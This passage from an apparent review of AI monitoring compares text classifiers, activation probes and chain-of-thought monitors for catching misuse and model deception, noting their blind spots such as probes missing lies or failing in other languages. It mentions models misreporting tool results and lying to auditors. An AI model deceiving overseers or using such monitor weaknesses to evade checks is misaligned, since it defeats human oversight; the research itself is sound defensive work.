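For misuse, a text classifier is a good choice when the company has labelled examples and can afford to run it on every request. It also keeps working when the company replaces the chatbot, whereas a probe usually needs retraining. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested several monitors on GPT-4o. It mentions that a much smaller text model, fine-tuned on more data, did as well as or slightly better than the best probes at detecting harassment and violence.

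Without many labels, the simplest option is to ask a language model whether the text is harmful. Tillman and Mossing found that this was a strong baseline, and that probes could beat it with enough training data. With little data, the most effective method was to add a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and train a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. This needs an extra pass through the model, so it loses much of an ordinary probe's compute savings. Probes on sparse autoencoder features avoid the extra pass and did well with plenty of data, but those trained only on English did relatively poorly on other languages.

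A probe is most useful when a company runs its own model and needs to check every request with little extra compute. If missed attacks could do serious harm, the company can set a low cut-off for the probe and send anything it flags to a text classifier. How well the two work together depends on how much their mistakes differ. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe followed by a strong classifier was sometimes slightly better than the classifier alone. But when Tillman and Mossing combined a probe with the model's own yes-or-no answer, the result was no better than the more accurate of the two.

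Reading the text is enough to detect deception when the transcript contains the evidence, such as a tool result that the model misreports. A monitor that also reads the chain of thought can catch more, as long as the model still writes its reasoning legibly. Reading activations is most useful when nothing in the text shows that the model lied. Even then, a company should first ask the model whether it was truthful and check the probabilities it assigns to its answers, because in *Telling FIBS* this worked about as well as the activation probe.

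Cooney and colleagues distinguish using a lie detector as one of several auditing tools from using it to support a confident claim, such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. Current probes are good enough to serve as one of several tools, because auditors can follow up on a high score by questioning the model further or searching its training data. They are not reliable enough to support a confident claim, because a low score could mean either that the model is honest or that the probe missed a lie.
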